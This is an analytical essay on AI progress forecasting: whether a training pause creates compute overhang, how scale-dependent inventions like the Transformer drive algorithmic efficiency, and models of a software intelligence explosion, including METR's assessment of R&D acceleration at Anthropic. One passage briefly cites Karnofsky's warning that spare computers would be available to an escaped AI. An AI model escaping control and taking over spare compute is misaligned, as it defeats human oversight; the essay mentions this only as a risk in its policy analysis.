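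In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger imagined a five-year worldwide ban on AI progress and looked for earlier cases in which a technology had caught up quickly after an outside interruption. He searched a database of 135 records, most of them tracking cost and production over time, and 21 historical case studies, and concluded that overhang is uncommon. Land speed records partly caught up after an interruption, but the gain did not last, and few people were working on them. Something similar may have happened to the US navy between the world wars, but not to the navies of the other great powers.

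This is evidence against assuming that every pause leads to a rush, but it is less reassuring about AI. An overhang requires an important input to keep improving while everything else stops. When work on most technologies stops, so does the research they depend on, but companies would keep making the chips used in AI training for other purposes, including running existing models.

A pause could still slow the growth in chips. AI companies pay for much of the increase in production with money they make or expect to make from better models. If they could no longer train those models, some would cancel orders, and manufacturers would build fewer factories. In the third row of the table, chips grow by 50% a year instead of doubling, which cuts the jump to 2.25-fold and leaves the largest run after the pause about ten months behind where it would have been without one. It is uncertain how much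 growth would slow, since roughly half of AI compute may go to running models, and demand for that could keep growing.

If a pause came after human-level AI existed, a ban on training alone would not stop the AI population from growing. It might even grow faster, because companies could use every new chip to run more copies. Governments could also limit the number of copies, but Karnofsky warned that this would leave many computers for an escaped AI to use. He borrowed Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A pause that also covered chip production would leave fewer computers available, but it would not remove those already built.

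Governments can also avoid a sudden jump by lifting the restriction gradually. In the last row of the table, they let the largest run triple each year after the pause, and it takes about 3.4 years to catch up with the supply of chips. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the same essay in which Altman warned of an overhang, suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast their training compute grows. An overhang is more an argument against ending a pause abruptly than against pausing at all. Lifting the restriction gradually is politically difficult, because a government that has just ended an unpopular ban must keep a weaker one in place for years, and laboratories in other countries must accept it too.

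Some of the options Chan and colleagues propose for controlling AI research would reduce pause overhang, though they do not discuss it. They suggest that governments consider limits on how much AI capabilities can increase within a given period, ways to halt particular research workloads in data centres, and tools for checking that countries keep to an agreement. Capabilities are harder to measure than compute, but limiting them would also cover gains from better algorithms. Researchers could spend a pause finding such algorithms on small models, then apply them as soon as it ended, and a cap on compute would not prevent the resulting jump in capabilities.

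## Large algorithmic improvements and automated AI research

Researchers who worked on small models during a pause might not recognise the best algorithms they found, because some improvements bring most of their benefit at large scale. This dependence on scale also makes past progress hard to interpret. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling every eight months. A steady stream of inventions could produce such a smooth trend, but so could one or two inventions whose benefit grew with the size of the models.

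### The record of algorithmic progress

In 2013 Katja Grace compared the gains from hardware and algorithms over several decades in fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation. Algorithmic gains were 50–100% as large as hardware gains, and mostly came in small steps that formed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes this review and adds that Grace considered the figures optimistic, partly because people are more likely to notice problems on which progress is fast.

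Algorithmic progress in language models has been less even. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) undid improvements to a small Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements had each made training less than twice as efficient. Together, the improvements and the Transformer design itself gave a 7.9-fold efficiency gain over the LSTM, an older design, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for changes the researchers could not test still left the total below 100-fold.

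They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolated an advantage of 352-fold at the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, added a factor of 3.7, and this benefit also grows with scale. All other changes together added a factor of only 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

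The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the results for LSTMs are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute that nobody tested. The two changes kept their majority share when Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference in scaling by 25% either way, but their total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better training data may explain part of the gap. *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, which learned from a larger model and kept 97% of that model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

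A single invention can look like continuing progress if its benefit grows with compute. Compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the efficiency advantage of a modern Transformer over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, or 19-fold over six years, even if nobody invents anything new. The modern Transformer here is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its network for each token. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about twofold, so the rate of progress measured against that baseline is zero. Both measurements are correct and differ only in the choice of baseline.

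The Transformer therefore fits none of the three kinds of gain neatly. Researchers invented it once, but it raised the growth of effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency gain) from 4.1-fold to about 6.7-fold a year. The higher rate lasts only while laboratories keep increasing compute. If compute stopped growing, only a one-time gain would remain.

This is a problem for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates on fixed hardware. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing once they have outgrown the available compute. They also give a reason to doubt that AI would stall at that point. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit growing compute because their own compute was growing, and an AI confined to fixed hardware would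 have good reason to look for algorithms that suit fixed compute instead.

### When research feeds back into itself

Automated research could turn a series of one-time improvements into sustained acceleration if each one helped AI find the next quickly enough. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, describes the process with a law of motion taken from the economics of growth:

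dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of AI technology, R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. At λ = 0.5, four times as much research only doubles the pace of progress. The exponent β, which is above 0, reflects how much harder improvements become to find as the technology advances.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, and research output rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises with A only if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency take if the first takes a year and researchers duplicate no work (λ = 1).

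| r | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 24 months | 57 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 7.6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1.9 | 12 months | 3.2 months | 0.6 months |

Total improvement has a ceiling if Yudkowsky's k is below 1, but if r is below 1, the technology still improves without limit, at a percentage rate that keeps falling. At r = 1, growth is already exponential.

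In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of AI research. Their central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9, with 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. An estimate from computer chess is lower, at 0.83. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else held research back, progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half.

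Whether r is 1.2 or 1.9 matters a great deal if AI efficiency has a limit. Under the table's assumptions, efficiency must rise about 130-fold for progress to become ten times as fast at r = 1.9, but a millionfold at r = 1.2. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency can rise by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude after automation. At the low end of that range, which is a millionfold gain, an explosion with r = 1.2 would reach the limit just as progress became ten times as fast.

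### Temporary and lasting acceleration

Tadepalli counts an acceleration as a software intelligence explosion only if better technology keeps raising the growth rate, however advanced the technology becomes. Formally, the percentage rise in the growth rate for each 1% rise in the level of technology, A, must stay above some positive number as A goes to infinity. If automation raised growth from 10% to 20% a year and the remaining human work then kept it at 20%, the acceleration would not qualify.

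Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". If training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then making that process a thousand times as efficient reduces the total compute needed by just under half. A spurt can also end because an algorithm is near its limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. A long enough spurt could still transform AI, so an acceleration that doesn't meet Tadepalli's definition could still be harmful.

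Tadepalli finds that growth can keep accelerating only if AI improves fast enough in both capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks, so it rises when AI does them better as well as when it does them with less compute.

Greater efficiency alone is not enough because people still have to do the tasks that AI can't. Suppose that AI can do 90% of the tasks and that research needs all of them in fixed proportions. Human researchers can concentrate on the last 10% and get ten times as much of it done, but no amount of AI labour can then raise total output more than tenfold. If a surplus of some kinds of work can partly make up for a shortage of others, as in Tadepalli's central case, the ceiling is about 370-fold. Greater capability alone is not enough either, because if a laboratory's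 computers can do the work of 1,000 people, enabling them to do more kinds of work only divides the same amount of labour among more tasks.

Each kind of improvement therefore has its own returns, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) by comparing growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in laboratory staff, about 2.4-fold. For capability, he uses the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that this length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software and estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. From these figures he estimates capability returns of 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22).

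Both returns were above 1, producing an explosion, in 49% of his simulations. He drew the inputs from the range of published estimates, and he cautions that this share is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, as it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

The efficiency estimate depends heavily on what counts as research effort and how fast efficiency improves. Tadepalli counts only staff, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff and experimental compute each tripled every year. If total research effort also tripled every year, the same growth in efficiency would give returns of only 0.84. Ho's best guess is that training efficiency improves about tenfold a year. If efficiency in running models improved as fast, Tadepalli's method would give returns of 2.7.

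### Compute for training and experiments

Estimates of r from past data also include gains that may have come from larger training runs rather than from research, as Ho points out for Epoch AI. The estimate for language models is 1.89, but if growing compute accounts for more than 47% of the measured growth in efficiency, r falls below 1 on fixed hardware. The scale-dependent changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified account for 88% of the gains in their reconstruction. Researchers had to discover those changes, so r should not be reduced by the full 88%, but the share is large enough to make estimates only modestly above 1 unreliable.

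AI researchers would also need compute to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how far extra labour can replace compute by studying how four AI companies changed their mix of the two as wages and compute prices changed between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, compute and labour were close substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. When they instead counted how many experiments each company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, the elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

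If compute and labour are substitutes, r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If they are strong complements, research output reaches a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible because it would mean that even a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion.

The data cannot settle which model is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, nine times as much as its final training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the ratio changed over the years, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong. AI could also test more ideas on the same machines if it can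 learn to predict large-scale results from small experiments.

Experiments and training runs take time too. Tadepalli's equation treats improvement as continuous, and when growth keeps accelerating, A reaches infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero. If a round always takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year, and four finite improvements cannot add up to infinity.

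However, growth can still accelerate when every round takes the same amount of time. Suppose the gain in each round equals the square of the current level. With three-month rounds, a level that starts at 1 rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 within a year. Slow training runs therefore rule out infinite growth in a finite time but not sustained acceleration, which would come in fewer, larger jumps.

### What AI has contributed so far

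If past progress depended mainly on rare inventions like the Transformer, it matters whether AI can make such inventions as well as small refinements. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars on each run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at greater expense. This suggests that AI has so far been better at exhausting easy improvements than at starting new lines of research, though one benchmark is limited evidence about the whole field.

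Small refinements can still add up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results of eleven weeks that METR staff spent at Anthropic in 2026, examining internal data and interviewing employees. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Progress across all developers sped up by a factor of only 1.4, which may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests.

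Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is a reason to take continued acceleration seriously, but a bottleneck may not be visible until progress reaches it.

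METR's result is best described as a higher growth rate. Because it compares two periods, it can show that progress became faster but not that it will keep getting faster. The increase could even be part of a one-time gain, if companies are still adopting coding agents and progress returns to its old pace once they finish. Cunningham and colleagues cite one change that cannot continue for long. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, and it cannot grow 100-fold again.

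In February 2026, Ho noted in a piece for Epoch AI that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thought better data was a more likely explanation than inventions whose benefit grows with scale. This weakens the case that software progress must wait for larger training runs, but it does not remove the limit on experiments.

Several more periods of data would help distinguish the three kinds of gain. If Anthropic's old pace was 10 points a year and its recent pace is 19, another year at about 19 would indicate a higher growth rate, and a return to 10 would indicate a one-time gain. A rise to 30, followed by further increases, would be evidence of sustained acceleration. The increases would have to be large, because METR's estimates are too uncertain to show small ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration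 by fitting steady and accelerating curves to past scores and comparing how well each predicted scores left out of the fit. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by models that reason at length before answering. The arrival of those models could itself be a one-time gain, so the test needs to be repeated on later generations.

Companies are also adding staff and chips, so even a growth rate that kept rising would not show that AI was sustaining it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software progress would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic employees reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, or 9% per point over the 16 points gained since February 2025. Such self-reports are probably too high, but the gain per point also seems to be rising. To find out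 whether it has passed 15%, companies would need to measure how much more research each new model makes possible with the same staff and computers, and publish what they spend on people, experiments and running AI researchers.
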